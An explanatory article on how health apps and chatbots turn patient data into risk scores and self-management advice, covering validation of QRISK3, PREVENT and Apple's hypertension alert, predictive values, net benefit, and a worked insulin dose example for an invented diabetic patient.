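# Personalised risk assessment and automated self-management advice in health apps: safety checks, physician review and accountability

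## How an app turns a patient's data into advice

Some health software uses a person's data to estimate how likely they are to be ill or come to harm, then recommends an action, such as seeing a doctor this week or injecting less insulin tonight. Doctors have used printed risk charts for decades, but they read the charts themselves and then decided what to tell the patient. An app on a phone or watch shows its result directly to the patient, sometimes before any clinician has seen the case.

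A risk score is an estimated probability that a person has a stated condition or will develop it within a stated time. Automated advice is a recommendation that software makes to a patient based on that patient's own data. The two usually go together, but a website may show only a score, such as a 12% ten-year risk of heart attack, and a chatbot may recommend rest and fluids without showing a probability.

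Carol, an invented patient, is 58 and has type 2 diabetes. She injects a long-acting insulin once a day to control her blood glucose between meals and overnight, and a rapid-acting insulin at mealtimes to limit the rise from food. She also takes a drug for high blood pressure. Too little insulin does most of its damage over years, but too much can push her glucose low enough to leave her confused or unconscious (hypoglycaemia), so a wrong number on her phone can harm her the same evening.

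### The steps, from sensor to patient

The Apple Watch's hypertension alert, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in September 2025, is a useful example because Apple (2025) has published how it works. An optical sensor on the wrist records changes in blood volume under the skin for 60 seconds about every two hours, and the software keeps only the recordings made while the wearer sat still. A machine-learning model then gives each recording a score for the risk of hypertension. The score is not a blood pressure reading, and the wearer never sees one.

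The app then applies a threshold, the score at which its message to the patient changes. It discards samples taken during sleep, averages the remaining scores over 30 days and compares the average with the threshold. Only wearers whose average is above the threshold get advice, which consists of a notification of possible hypertension and a log for recording readings from an ordinary arm cuff.

Advice may go through two further steps before it reaches the patient. The first is a safety check, an automatic test that can block, change or redirect the advice. The feature described in the clearance document from FDA (2025) has a modest check, which stops it from sending a notification when it has too little data. The second step is physician review. Depending on the product, a clinician may approve advice before it goes out, watch the exchange live, or examine cases afterwards. Apple's alert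 has no physician review, so a clinician hears of it only if the wearer contacts one. The wearer may respond to the alert by measuring their blood pressure with a cuff for a month, or may dismiss it.

A mistake at any step carries through to the end. Suppose Carol uses an app that recommends insulin doses, and she forgets to log a correction dose she injected at three o'clock. At four, the app calculates correctly from what she logged but recommends too high a dose. An accurate score with a badly placed threshold can also cause harm, as can sound advice that the patient misreads.

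General chatbots combine the middle steps of the sequence. One language model processes Carol's message and generates a reply, typically with no explicit score or fixed threshold, so any estimate of urgency behind the reply is hidden. Researchers can check a calculator's calibration, meaning how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the events happen, but a chatbot often provides no predicted risk to check, so they have to grade the advice itself.

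### Kinds of app

Risk calculators are the simplest type. General practitioners in England use QRISK3, which is also available to anyone on a website. It takes age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and a list of diagnoses, and calculates the chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The inputs include type 2 diabetes and blood-pressure treatment, so Carol could fill it in herself, but she would still need to work out what to do about the result.

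A symptom checker starts from a complaint. In Ada, from the Berlin company Ada Health, the user answers a series of questions, then sees possible causes and a suggestion of how soon to seek care.

Dose advisers go further and recommend an amount of a drug. In November 2025 the sensor maker Dexcom (2025) announced FDA clearance for Smart Basal, a dose adviser for adults with type 2 diabetes who take the long-acting insulin glargine U-100. A clinician sets the starting dose. The app then recommends a long-acting dose every day, based on readings from a glucose sensor under the skin and the doses the user logs. It cuts the recommendation after low glucose, by an amount the clinician chose in advance, and stops adjusting it once glucose stays steadily in the target range. A doctor has to activate the feature, which Dexcom's 2026 help page *What is the Smart Basal feature in my app?* describes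 as in limited release.

Smart Basal adjusts only one of Carol's two insulins, the long-acting one, and Dexcom's announcement does not mention people who also inject at meals. If her lunchtime dose sends her glucose low, the rule as described could lower her long-acting dose, even though that dose did not cause the low.

Wearable alerts such as Apple's run in the background and need nothing from the user after set-up. Carol is a poor fit for Apple's alert too, because the FDA cleared it only for adults aged 22 and over with no previous diagnosis of hypertension, and not for monitoring the effect of treatment. If she switched it on anyway, a month without a notification would not be evidence that her drug works.

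Chronic-disease coaching continues for months. *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, by Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, describes an asthma tool, still under study, that detects variations in the patient's recorded voice, calculates a "Respiratory Symptoms Risk Score" and alerts the patient to start treatment. The paper also describes remote monitoring for diabetes that turns glucose levels, exercise and eating habits into meal plans and exercise routines, which is closer to what Carol would get.

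General AI chatbots are the newest and least specific kind. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health lets users connect their medical records and fitness apps and ask any question. Many people use ordinary ChatGPT instead. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) describes a 42-year-old Texan who asks ChatGPT, rather than her doctor, about symptoms from her weight-loss injections.

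### How many people use them

Polls measure chatbot use and very little else. In a survey of 1,343 US adults that ended on March 2, KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Sixteen percent of all adults had used it to help decide whether to seek medical care for a physical problem, and 13% had put their own medical information, such as test results, into a chatbot.

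The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and published the results in two reports. The August report, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), found that 34% ever use chatbots for health, with 25% using them to try to find the cause of symptoms and 15% to decide whether to see a doctor. The October report, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own healthcare for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. Both results can hold because the October question was about a doctor's use of AI, which people may mind more than using it on their own phones.

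Gallup found a lower share, 25%, among more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. The polls asked different questions, so their results shouldn't be read as a trend. KFF has asked the same question more than once, and the share using AI for health at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in its May poll (KFF, 2026).

The University of Utah's *Can smartwatches guard against hypertension?* gives the closest figure to a count for wearables, an estimated 30 million Apple Watch users in the United States. Only those with a recent model can get the hypertension alert.

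KFF found that 58% of people who used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. But *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports that 14% of recent users in the Gallup survey said AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. Gallup projects this to 14 million adults, which looks high unless it counted recent users more broadly. If recent users are a quarter of American adults, they number roughly 67 million, and 14% of them would be about 9 million.

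### What goes missing without a clinician

Software that advises clinicians, usually called clinical decision support, came before software that advises patients. It includes tools such as alerts in the electronic record and guidance on treatment. Dullabh writes in *New Performance Measurement Framework for Realizing Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* that the field has traditionally concentrated on clinicians at the point of care, and that much less is known about tools that serve patients.

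To get FDA clearance for its alert, Apple had to compare the feature with a product already on the market, Viz HCM, which looks for signs of a heart-muscle disease in an electrocardiogram (ECG). A clinician runs Viz HCM in a hospital or clinic and can view the tracing next to the result, while Apple's feature sends a notification to a lay person at home.

Suppose Carol feels shaky and sweaty at four in the afternoon and types that into a chatbot. A nurse in the room would prick her finger, take her blood pressure and ask whether she ate lunch after injecting insulin for it. The nurse might also see in her record that her long-acting dose went up on Monday. A chatbot can get some of this information. It can generate follow-up questions, use her record if she has connected it, and use her glucose sensor's readings in place of the finger-prick if it receives them. The physical examination is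 harder to replace, and so is the clinician's sense of which fact matters. Carol may not mention Monday's change because she has no reason to think it relevant.

In *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026), the physician Naheed Ali gives the example of someone who asks which supplements help with constant tiredness. They will probably get a list of supplements, and may not be prompted to consider thyroid trouble, sleep apnoea or depression. This person asked the wrong question, and a doctor would have changed it. Patients are also badly placed to notice what is missing. Dullabh and colleagues cite emerging evidence that people mistake a model's confident tone for accuracy.

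Comparison with a clinician is not always fair, though, because for some users the alternative may well have been a search engine, or nothing. In KFF's March poll, 19% of AI health users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for using AI, and 18% (38% of those under 30) said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

### How often an alert is right

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of well people whom it does not flag. Both are calculated from people whose condition is already known. Someone looking at an alert does not yet know whether the patient is ill, so they need the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct.

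Take 10,000 users, of whom 1% are ill, and an app with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Of the 100 ill users it alerts 90 and misses 10. Of the 9,900 well users it wrongly alerts 10%, which is 990. That makes 1,080 alerts, 90 of them right, or 8.3%. The result surprises most people the first time, because the app sounds 90% accurate. The trouble is that well people outnumber ill ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them swamps the true alerts. In general:

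positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of users who are ill. If it rises from 1% to 10% and the app stays the same, there are 900 true alerts and 900 false ones, so half of the alerts are correct. The negative predictive value is the share of people without an alert who are well. In the 1% example it is 99.9%.

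Apple chose the threshold for its hypertension alert to avoid false alarms, so the alert misses many cases. In its validation study, 585 participants had hypertension by cuff measurement and 1,278 did not. The alert caught 241 of the 585, a sensitivity of 41.2%, which Apple's paper generously describes as notifying "nearly half" of users with hypertension. Specificity was 92.3%. Of the 99 false alerts, 53 went to people whose blood pressure was above normal but short of hypertension, so those alerts still had some value. Overall, 70.9% of alerts were correct. Whether the trade-off is a good one depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, which statisticians formalise as net benefit.

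That 70.9% comes from a group in which 31.4% had hypertension, partly because Apple deliberately recruited people at higher risk. Researchers at the University of Utah, the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere applied the same sensitivity and specificity to national survey data. Among adults under 30, an alert raises the probability of hypertension from 14% to 47%. Among those 60 and over, it raises the probability from 45% to 81%, but a user in this group who gets no alert still has a 34% chance of having the condition. Across all eligible adults, the negative predictive value is 79.0%, according to figures in HealthDay's *Apple Watch May Not Identify All Individuals With Undiagnosed Hypertension*, so about one in five users who get no alert has hypertension.

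Viz HCM, the hospital product, has a specificity of 99.1%, far higher than the watch's. But the disease it looks for affects only 0.2% of patients, so only 13.7% of its alerts are correct. That is acceptable for a cardiologist, who can identify the false alerts by looking at the tracing and ordering a heart ultrasound. When an app sends alerts straight to patients, each patient has to arrange those checks.

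## What a personal risk score means and how it is validated

Suppose Carol fills in an online heart calculator and gets a result of 12%. This means that of 100 people who gave the same answers, about 12 would have a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years and 88 would not. The calculation can't show whether Carol is one of the 12. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) offers doctors much the same wording for explaining a risk to a patient.

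Carol's risk score depends on which questions the calculator includes. QRISK3 has no field for exercise or diet, so her 100 people include women who swim every morning and women who rarely leave the house. If it included swimming, Carol would belong to a different group with a different risk, and both figures would be right for their groups. If she leaves out her cholesterol, the QRISK software fills in an average for her age, sex and ethnicity, so her result partly describes an average woman of 58.

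Calculators also differ in what they predict. QRISK3 covers coronary heart disease, strokes caused by a clot, and transient ischaemic attacks (short-lived "mini-strokes"). PREVENT, the American Heart Association's calculator, includes heart failure, which QRISK3 leaves out. In *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison*, Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues (2026) applied both definitions to the same 170,613 women in UK Biobank, a research study of about half a million British volunteers. Over ten years, 4.2% of the women had an event by QRISK3's definition and 1.9% by PREVENT's, so Carol could get quite different numbers from the two calculators without either being wrong.

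### Why two sound models can disagree about one person

Developers build a model from a sample of patients, and a different sample would have given them a slightly different model. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, measured how much this could change one patient's estimated risk. They started with 40,830 people who had had a heart attack, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days, and fitted a model that used eight facts about each patient, such as age and blood pressure, to estimate the risk of death. They then drew a new sample of the same size from the original patients, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, rebuilt the model from scratch and recorded its prediction for every patient. They did this 500 times, a method called bootstrapping. A patient with a 20% risk under the original model got estimates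 between 15% and 25% from the rebuilt models.

Next they repeated the exercise as if they had data on only 500 patients, 35 of whom had died. For a patient with a 20% risk under the original model, the estimated risk now ranged from about 0% to 80%.

More data reduces this kind of instability, but it does not settle which choices the developers should make. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) used records from 3.86 million patients (a count given in a correction to the paper) to produce six versions of the QRISK calculation. The first used the inputs of QRISK2, the older model, and later versions added the new inputs of QRISK3, other known risk factors, the calendar year, the region and a different way of filling in missing values. A careful team could defend any of the six, but women with a risk of 9% to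 10% in the first version had risks spread from 4.4% to 16.3% in the last.

Calendar year made the biggest difference. Heart disease and stroke had been falling by about 4% a year, so a model that pools records from 1998 to 2015 overstates the risk of someone who uses it today. English guidance recommends considering a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, from a ten-year risk of 10%, and Pate and colleagues estimated that the choice of model version could change the eligibility of 3.8 million people. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data* compares QRISK3 with a version that lets risk vary between general practices. Of the people with a QRISK3 score between 10.5% and 11.5%, 24.4% scored below 10% on the other version.

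In their 2025 paper, Riley and colleagues argue that developers should always calculate an uncertainty interval, a range of plausible values around a single risk figure, but they don't recommend showing it to every patient by default. Some people find it upsetting or confusing. But the patient groups they consulted generally wanted to see it. One member, whose family had heard a consultant give a "70% chance of survival", wondered afterwards how reliable that figure could have been.

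Uncertainty can also change the decision. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 5% or more. The model's formula puts his risk at 5.1%, so he would have the biopsy, but he would decline it if he used the average across all his plausible risks, which is 4.7%. A doctor can explain how close the decision is, but an app that shows only "5.1%" makes it seem clear.

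### Ranking people well and still giving them the wrong number

Researchers judge a risk score on two separate qualities. One is discrimination, which is how well the score separates people who go on to fall ill from people who do not. It is usually measured by the area under the curve, also called the c-statistic. For a heart attack score, this is the chance that a randomly chosen person who later had a heart attack had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking 1.

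The c-statistic summarises a model's performance across a whole group, so it can be high even when individual predictions are unstable. In the heart-attack experiment, the model developed from 500 patients had a c-statistic of 0.82, slightly higher than the 0.80 of the model developed from 40,830, so a developer comparing only c-statistics would have chosen the worse model.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. The simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio. If 1,000 users have an average score of 12%, the expected number of events is 120. If only 90 happen, the ratio is 0.75 and the scores were too high on average. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out to give a ratio of 1, so researchers also calculate a calibration slope, which relates observed risk to predicted risk across the range. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope usually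 means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low. Research teams calculate slopes in different ways, so slopes from different papers often can't be compared.

If an app doubled every score from a well-calibrated model, a user with a 6% risk would see 12% and a user with a 20% risk would see 40%. The c-statistic would stay the same because the users would still be ranked in the same order, but every user would see the wrong risk.

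*Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* tests three heart-risk scores on Chinese adults, including 63,845 men. Among the men, the c-statistic was 0.675 for the Pooled Cohort Equations, an older American score, and 0.685 for PREVENT, so the two were about equally good at ranking men by risk. But for every 100 events that the older score predicted, about 65 happened, and for every 100 that PREVENT predicted, about 129 happened. If those errors were the same at every risk level, a man with 10% on the older score would really have a risk of about 6.5%, and a man with 10% on PREVENT about 13%. Even China-PAR, the Chinese score, overestimated risk among women, with about 52 events for every 100 predicted. Developers can often correct this kind of error by recalibrating, which means rescaling the predictions to fit local rates, but somebody has to check those rates first.

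### Testing QRISK3 and PREVENT on new people

External validation means testing a finished model on people whose data was not used to build it. How much this shows depends on how different those people are from the original population. In *Independent external validation of the QRISK3 cardiovascular disease risk prediction model*, Parsons, Liu and colleagues (2023) distinguish reproducibility (performance in a population much like the original) from transportability (performance in a population unlike it).

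The original test of QRISK3 was of the easier kind, because the practices used to test the model were in the same country and used the same computer system as those used to build it. In *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*, Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017) randomly divided 1,309 English general practices into 981 for building the model and 328 for testing it. The test practices had 2.67 million patients aged 25 to 84. The c-statistic was 0.88 in women and 0.86 in men. The average predicted risk was 4.7% in women and 6.4% in men, while the observed risks were 5.8% and 7.5%. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues call the model well calibrated because predicted and observed risks were close in each tenth of the risk range, but on average about a fifth more events happened than it predicted.

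The tool probably works less well for Carol than those headline figures suggest. Among women with type 2 diabetes, the c-statistic was only 0.70. Age probably explains part of the difference. In a group aged 25 to 84, easy comparisons, such as ranking an 80-year-old above a 30-year-old, raise the c-statistic considerably. Women with type 2 diabetes are more alike in age and risk, so ranking them is harder.

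Parsons and colleagues tested QRISK3 on 403,370 members of UK Biobank, who joined the study at about 40 to 69. The c-statistic fell to 0.72 in women and 0.70 in men, and below 0.62 in people aged 65 or older. QRISK3 also overpredicted events by as much as 20%. Two features of the study could have contributed to this overprediction. Only 5.5% of the people invited to join Biobank did so, and these volunteers tend to be healthier than the general population. The study also counted events from hospital and death records only, whereas 25.6% of events in the data behind QRISK3 appeared only in the general practice record. Missing a quarter of events would make an accurate score look a third too high, so the way of counting could account for the whole gap.

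People who download a heart app choose to, as Biobank's volunteers did, so they may well be healthier than a typical practice's patients, and the app may well overestimate their risk. Pate and colleagues note that four-fifths of the people who tried an online "Heart Age" questionnaire in Britain were told that their heart was older than they were, which the researchers think is probably not true.

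PREVENT had a broader test. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Development and Validation of AHA’s PREVENT Equations* (2024), the developers built it from 25 data sets covering 3.28 million Americans. *Combination of Cardiovascular, Kidney, and Metabolic Diseases in a Syndrome Named Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic* reports that they then validated it in 21 other data sets with over 3 million people. The c-statistic was 0.79 in women and 0.76 in men, and the calibration slopes were 1.03 and 0.95. In a later study of more than 361,000 American patients, *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations*, the slopes were close to 1 in every racial and ethnic group, while the older Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated risk in all of them. The Chinese result, with 129 events for every 100 predicted among men, shows that accuracy in one country does not guarantee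 accuracy in another.

Diabetes can damage the kidneys, which then leak a protein called albumin into the urine. Khan, Matsushita and Sang (2024), in *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, report that among people with a marked leak the basic version had a calibration slope of 1.39, meaning that actual risk climbed faster than predicted risk. Adding a urine albumin test to the equation brought the slope to 1.05. If Carol's kidneys were leaking albumin and she used the basic version, she would probably get too low a number, and nothing on the screen would warn her.

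### Net benefit

Good discrimination and calibration still leave open whether acting on a score does more good than harm. The 10,000 users from the first section show the problem. Their app correctly alerted 90 ill people and wrongly alerted 990 well ones. Net benefit weighs the two against each other in one number:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here n is the number of users and p is the threshold risk, the lowest chance of illness at which a person would want the follow-up. Someone who would see a doctor at a 5% chance of illness accepts 19 needless visits for each useful one, so a false alarm counts as one-nineteenth of a caught case. At a threshold of 10%, the person accepts 9 needless visits for each useful one, and a false alarm counts as one-ninth.

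| Threshold risk | Alerts from the app | Alert everyone | Alert no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.004 | −0.042 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.002 | −0.100 | 0 |

At a 5% risk threshold, the net benefit is 90/10,000 − (990/10,000 × 1/19), or about +0.004. This is equivalent to finding 4 ill people per 1,000 users with no false alarms. At a 10% threshold, the same alerts give a net benefit of about −0.002, so users would be better off without the app.

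The app produces 11 false alarms for every true one, so it suits people who would tolerate more than 11. The break-even threshold is 8.3%, which is also the app's positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. In general, acting on an alert is better than doing nothing when the positive predictive value is higher than the threshold risk. A cheap follow-up with no side effects, such as a cuff reading, justifies a low threshold, while an invasive test needs a much higher one.

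### How Apple tested its hypertension alert

Apple judged its algorithm against 30-day average blood pressure readings from an ordinary upper-arm cuff. Participants, none of whom had been diagnosed with hypertension, measured their blood pressure at home twice a day for 30 days and wore the watch for at least 12 hours a day. Apple fixed the algorithm before the study began and tested it on new people, which is good practice because a threshold tuned on the test group would seem more accurate than it is.

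The alert flagged 53.7% of people with stage 2 hypertension, an average reading of 135/85 or above, but only 29.6% of those with stage 1, which starts at 130/80. It gave false alerts to 4.7% of people with normal blood pressure and 17.2% of those just above normal. Apple also found that the alert caught fewer cases in people under 60 and in thinner people, and gave them fewer false alarms.

Apple enrolled 2,229 people and analysed 1,863, excluding those who had too little data or had seriously broken the study's rules. People who take the watch off for days at a time will be more like those excluded, so the alert may catch fewer cases in daily life than in the study. Apple also lists 43.1% of those enrolled as female, about 961 people, and 54.5% of those analysed, about 1,015. Everyone analysed was also enrolled, so at least one of these percentages must be wrong.

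Apple reported sensitivity and specificity but not calibration, since the wearer never sees a probability. To work one out, a wearer has to combine their risk before the result with the result's likelihood ratio. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* gives a ratio of 5.35 for an alert and 0.64 for no alert. Multiplying the odds of having hypertension by the ratio gives the odds after the result. Adults under 30 start with a 14% chance, or odds of about 0.16. After an alert, multiplying by 5.35 gives odds of 0.87, or a 47% chance, the figure given in the first section. Without an alert, the chance falls only to about 9%.

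The alert looks less useful when judged by net benefit than by the 70.9% of its alerts that were correct. In Apple's study group, the alert is better than doing nothing at any threshold risk below 70.9%, but it also has to be better than telling everybody to use a cuff. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is about 0.12 for the alert and about 0.24 for the blanket advice, because the blanket advice reaches the 344 people with hypertension whom the watch missed. The alert has the higher net benefit only above a threshold of about 23%. Cuff readings are cheap and harmless, so many people would want one at a much lower risk than that.

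The calculation assumes that people follow the general advice, and they mostly don't. Guidelines already recommend routine screening, yet about half of the world's adults with hypertension do not know they have it. A smartwatch alert about a person's own risk may work where general advice has failed. Apple's study could not test this because it measured every participant's blood pressure anyway.

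### What consumer apps and their makers disclose

Apple, PREVENT and QRISK3 are unusually well documented. In *Review and Comparative Evaluation of Mobile Apps for Cardiovascular Risk Estimation*, Svenšek, Gosak and colleagues searched the Apple and Google stores in March 2023 and found 2,238 listings, or 1,063 after removing duplicates. Most were games or had nothing to do with risk. They installed 67 free English-language apps that looked relevant and rejected 49 for what they called incorrect content, such as lacking a prediction model, lacking evidence, or not asking about blood pressure or cholesterol. Another 2 failed for technical reasons, which left 16.

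Some of the 49 apps that failed may have deserved to pass. *Discrimination and calibration performances of non-laboratory-based and laboratory-based cardiovascular risk predictions*, a systematic review, found the same median c-statistic, 0.74, for heart-risk scores with and without blood tests, so an app that doesn't ask for cholesterol can still rank people well by risk. The 16 apps that passed are a bigger concern. Half of them used the Framingham score, which comes from American data. Svenšek and colleagues had three experts rate how easy the apps were to use, but did not check whether each app calculated its score correctly or whether the score was calibrated for the people who download it. Their conclusion that the apps are an appropriate tool for estimating risk therefore goes further than their evidence. Software can also miscalculate a validated score, as happened with QRISK2 in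 English general practices.

Two standards help researchers report and judge studies of prediction models. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test a model, whether with ordinary statistics or machine learning. Researchers should state where the data came from, whom they included, how they defined the outcome, why the sample was big enough and how they handled missing values. They should also report calibration as well as discrimination, give results for different groups of patients, and say whether others can get the model and code. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for judging such studies. Its user checks the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis for anything that could make the model seem better than it is.

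A maker can satisfy TRIPOD+AI with a bad model if it describes the model honestly. PROBAST is stricter, and few models pass. Riley and colleagues cite a review of 606 models for Covid-19 that found 545 at high risk of bias. Kastrati and colleagues used the older version of PROBAST on QRISK3, PREVENT and the European score SCORE2, and rated all three at high risk of bias. They marked PREVENT down because its developers left out people with missing data, and QRISK3 partly because general practices do not check every patient for conditions such as severe mental illness. Because one weak area puts the whole model at high risk, Carol can't use the overall rating to judge whether QRISK3 is better than a hobbyist's app, and the reasons behind it are more useful.

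### Whether the advice helps

None of these validation studies followed people to see whether they acted on their score or were healthier as a result. Net benefit doesn't measure this either, because it counts every alert to an ill person as a success, even if that person dismisses it.

The inputs to a risk score are signs of risk, and changing a sign doesn't necessarily change the risk. Among women of average age in the QRISK3 data, those on treatment for high blood pressure had a rate of heart disease and stroke about 70% higher than untreated women with the same blood pressure reading and other risk factors. This is because the treated women had high blood pressure to begin with, not because the tablets raised their risk. If Carol unticks the box for treated hypertension in the calculator, her 12% drops, but stopping the tablets would probably raise her risk. An app that looked for whichever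 change lowered her score most could therefore advise her to stop her medication, even if its model had passed every test of discrimination and calibration.

A randomised trial is needed to find out whether advice helps. Researchers would give the app to some people at random and not to others, then compare their outcomes. For Apple's alert, they would measure every participant's blood pressure a year later, including that of wearers who ignored the message.

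## From a score to a recommendation: thresholds and dose calculations

Carol's heart calculator shows her a 12% risk and leaves her to decide what to do, but other software can advise her or act for her. Suppose her glucose is 250 mg/dL before lunch, about twice her target. An app gives her information if it shows that reading or the chance of a problem later. It makes a suggestion if it adds something she could do, such as considering a correction dose, and leaves the decision to her. It gives an instruction if it names one specific act, such as injecting 7 units now. It takes an action if it carries out the act itself, for example by making a pump deliver the insulin.

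Insulin products differ in how much they automate. Jendle, Adolfsson and colleagues (2026), in *Insulin pens and the digital ecosystem*, distinguish connected pens, which record the time and size of each injection, from smart pen systems, which also use glucose sensor readings to recommend doses and send alerts. Automated delivery systems go further and adjust the insulin flow from a pump. In the US, the makers of dose advisers like Smart Basal must not intend them for automated dosing, according to Innolitics' *Dexcom Smart Basal* (2025), a copy of the FDA's decision. Insulet's SmartAdjust, which controls a pump, belongs to a separate class that the FDA calls automated glycemic controllers.

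It is hard to distinguish a suggestion from an instruction. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc, a diabetes app that patients talk to by voice or text, describes the app's output as "instructions", while Smart Basal's output is called "recommendations". Both give the patient a number of units to inject. Some older insulin calculators carried a notice that they should not be used for treatment, although treatment is the only use for a dose calculator. Someone who can't check the number will probably treat it as an instruction, however it is labelled.

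### What a risk figure does on its own

*Does information form matter when giving tailored risk information to patients* (Harris, Noble and Lowers, 2017) reviewed 11 studies, 8 of them randomised trials, in which patients received information about their own risks. The benefits were modest, which suggests that information alone is not enough and that the steps from a score to a recommendation also matter.

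In a trial in Hamburg, people aged 60 and over received a computer-generated report on their health risks. A year later, they used more preventive care than people who had received usual care, and more of them had healthy habits. But these gains seemed to be confined to people who had also attended a group session or had a home visit, and health outcomes such as hospital admissions were no better. A British trial sent similar reports to people aged 65 and over, with a letter encouraging them to talk to their doctor or nurse, but offered no meeting to go through the results. Only one of ten kinds of preventive care and one of four health behaviours improved, and with 14 comparisons, chance could account for much of that.

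Even beliefs about risk were hard to change. An American trial showed adults their ten-year risk of dying as a figure and a graph. Six months later, people who had been too optimistic about their risk of stroke had become more realistic, but those who had been too optimistic about their other risks had not. Harris and colleagues concluded that people need to discuss a risk figure with a clinician for it to be meaningful, which would limit how much of clinicians' time software can save.

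The studies are old and took place in clinics rather than on phones. A newer Australian platform, THRIVE, gives adults aged 30 to 65 risk assessments, health scores and action plans. *Evaluating a Digital Chronic Condition Prevention Intervention (THRIVE) in Australian General Practice*, by Singleton, Halcomb and colleagues, describes a plan to recruit 215 people from five practices and finish follow-up in December 2026. The study has no comparison group, so it can show whether people use THRIVE but not whether it makes them healthier.

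### Whose costs set the threshold

To turn a risk into advice, somebody has to choose a threshold, and the risk model can't supply it. Suppose an app estimates a 4% chance that Carol's glucose will fall dangerously low tonight, and it could advise her to eat a snack before bed. If the low was coming, the snack prevents a harm of size H. If it wasn't, the snack has a cost, C, in extra calories and a higher glucose reading in the morning. With p as the risk, the advice is worth giving when

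p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + H)

If Carol would accept 9 unnecessary snacks to prevent one low, H is 9 times C and the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. If the model estimates her risk at 4%, the app should not advise a snack. If she lives alone and fears that nobody would find her, she might accept 49 unnecessary snacks. The threshold is then 2%, and the app should advise a snack at the same 4% risk. Net benefit, from the previous section, applies this trade-off to a whole group of users.

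The choice of threshold also affects people other than Carol. Her partner, if she has one, would have to wake up and deal with a low, and a health service would pay for the ambulance. The app's maker may lose users who get tired of bedtime messages, so if it considered only its own interests, it could easily choose a higher threshold than Carol would.

Different people set the thresholds and doses for different products. A guideline committee set the 10% risk at which English doctors consider a statin, and Apple set the threshold for its hypertension alert. For Smart Basal, a clinician enters the starting and maximum doses. For UpDoc, a clinician sets the glucose targets, the maximum dose and the rules for changing it. But UpDoc also has a default target range for fasting glucose, which the company may later adjust under a plan the FDA authorised in advance. A busy clinician who leaves the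 default unchanged has accepted the company's judgement, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice.

### A lunch dose, worked through

Carol wants to know how much rapid-acting insulin to inject for a lunch containing 60 g of carbohydrate. Most mealtime calculators use some version of this formula:

dose = (carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate factor) + (glucose − target) ÷ sensitivity factor − active insulin

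The carbohydrate factor is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, which for Carol is 10. The sensitivity factor is how far one unit lowers her glucose, 50 mg/dL. Active insulin is the insulin still working from an earlier injection, and she has 1.5 units today. Her glucose is 250 mg/dL and her target is 120 mg/dL.

The meal dose is 60 ÷ 10 = 6 units, and the correction dose is (250 − 120) ÷ 50 = 2.6 units. Subtracting the 1.5 units still active leaves 7.1 units, which she would round to 7 because insulin pens deliver whole or half units.

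The target is a value judgement too. If her doctor raised it to 150 because she passed out from a low last year, the dose would be 6.5 units. She would have fewer lows but a higher average glucose.

If she types 600 g instead of 60, the meal part becomes 60 units and the total is 60 + 2.6 − 1.5 = 61.1 units. The arithmetic is right, but the dose is 54 units too high. At 50 mg/dL per unit, that excess is enough to lower her glucose by 2,700 mg/dL, when her glucose is only 250. A nurse would reject the dose at a glance, but the formula gives a result for any number entered, so it can't detect the typing error.

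Smaller mistakes can be harder to spot. The table shows the doses that different errors would produce for the same lunch, and where Carol's glucose would settle if her two factors were exactly right.

| What goes into the formula | Dose (units) | Expected glucose afterwards (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 7.1 | 120 |
| Active insulin left out | 8.6 | 45 |
| Glucose left blank and treated as zero | 2.1 | 370 |
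| 600 g typed instead of 60 g | 61.1 | far below survivable |

A dose of 8.6 units would not seem odd to someone who usually injects about 7, but it would take her blood glucose below 54 mg/dL, the level that diabetes trials count as clinically significant hypoglycaemia.

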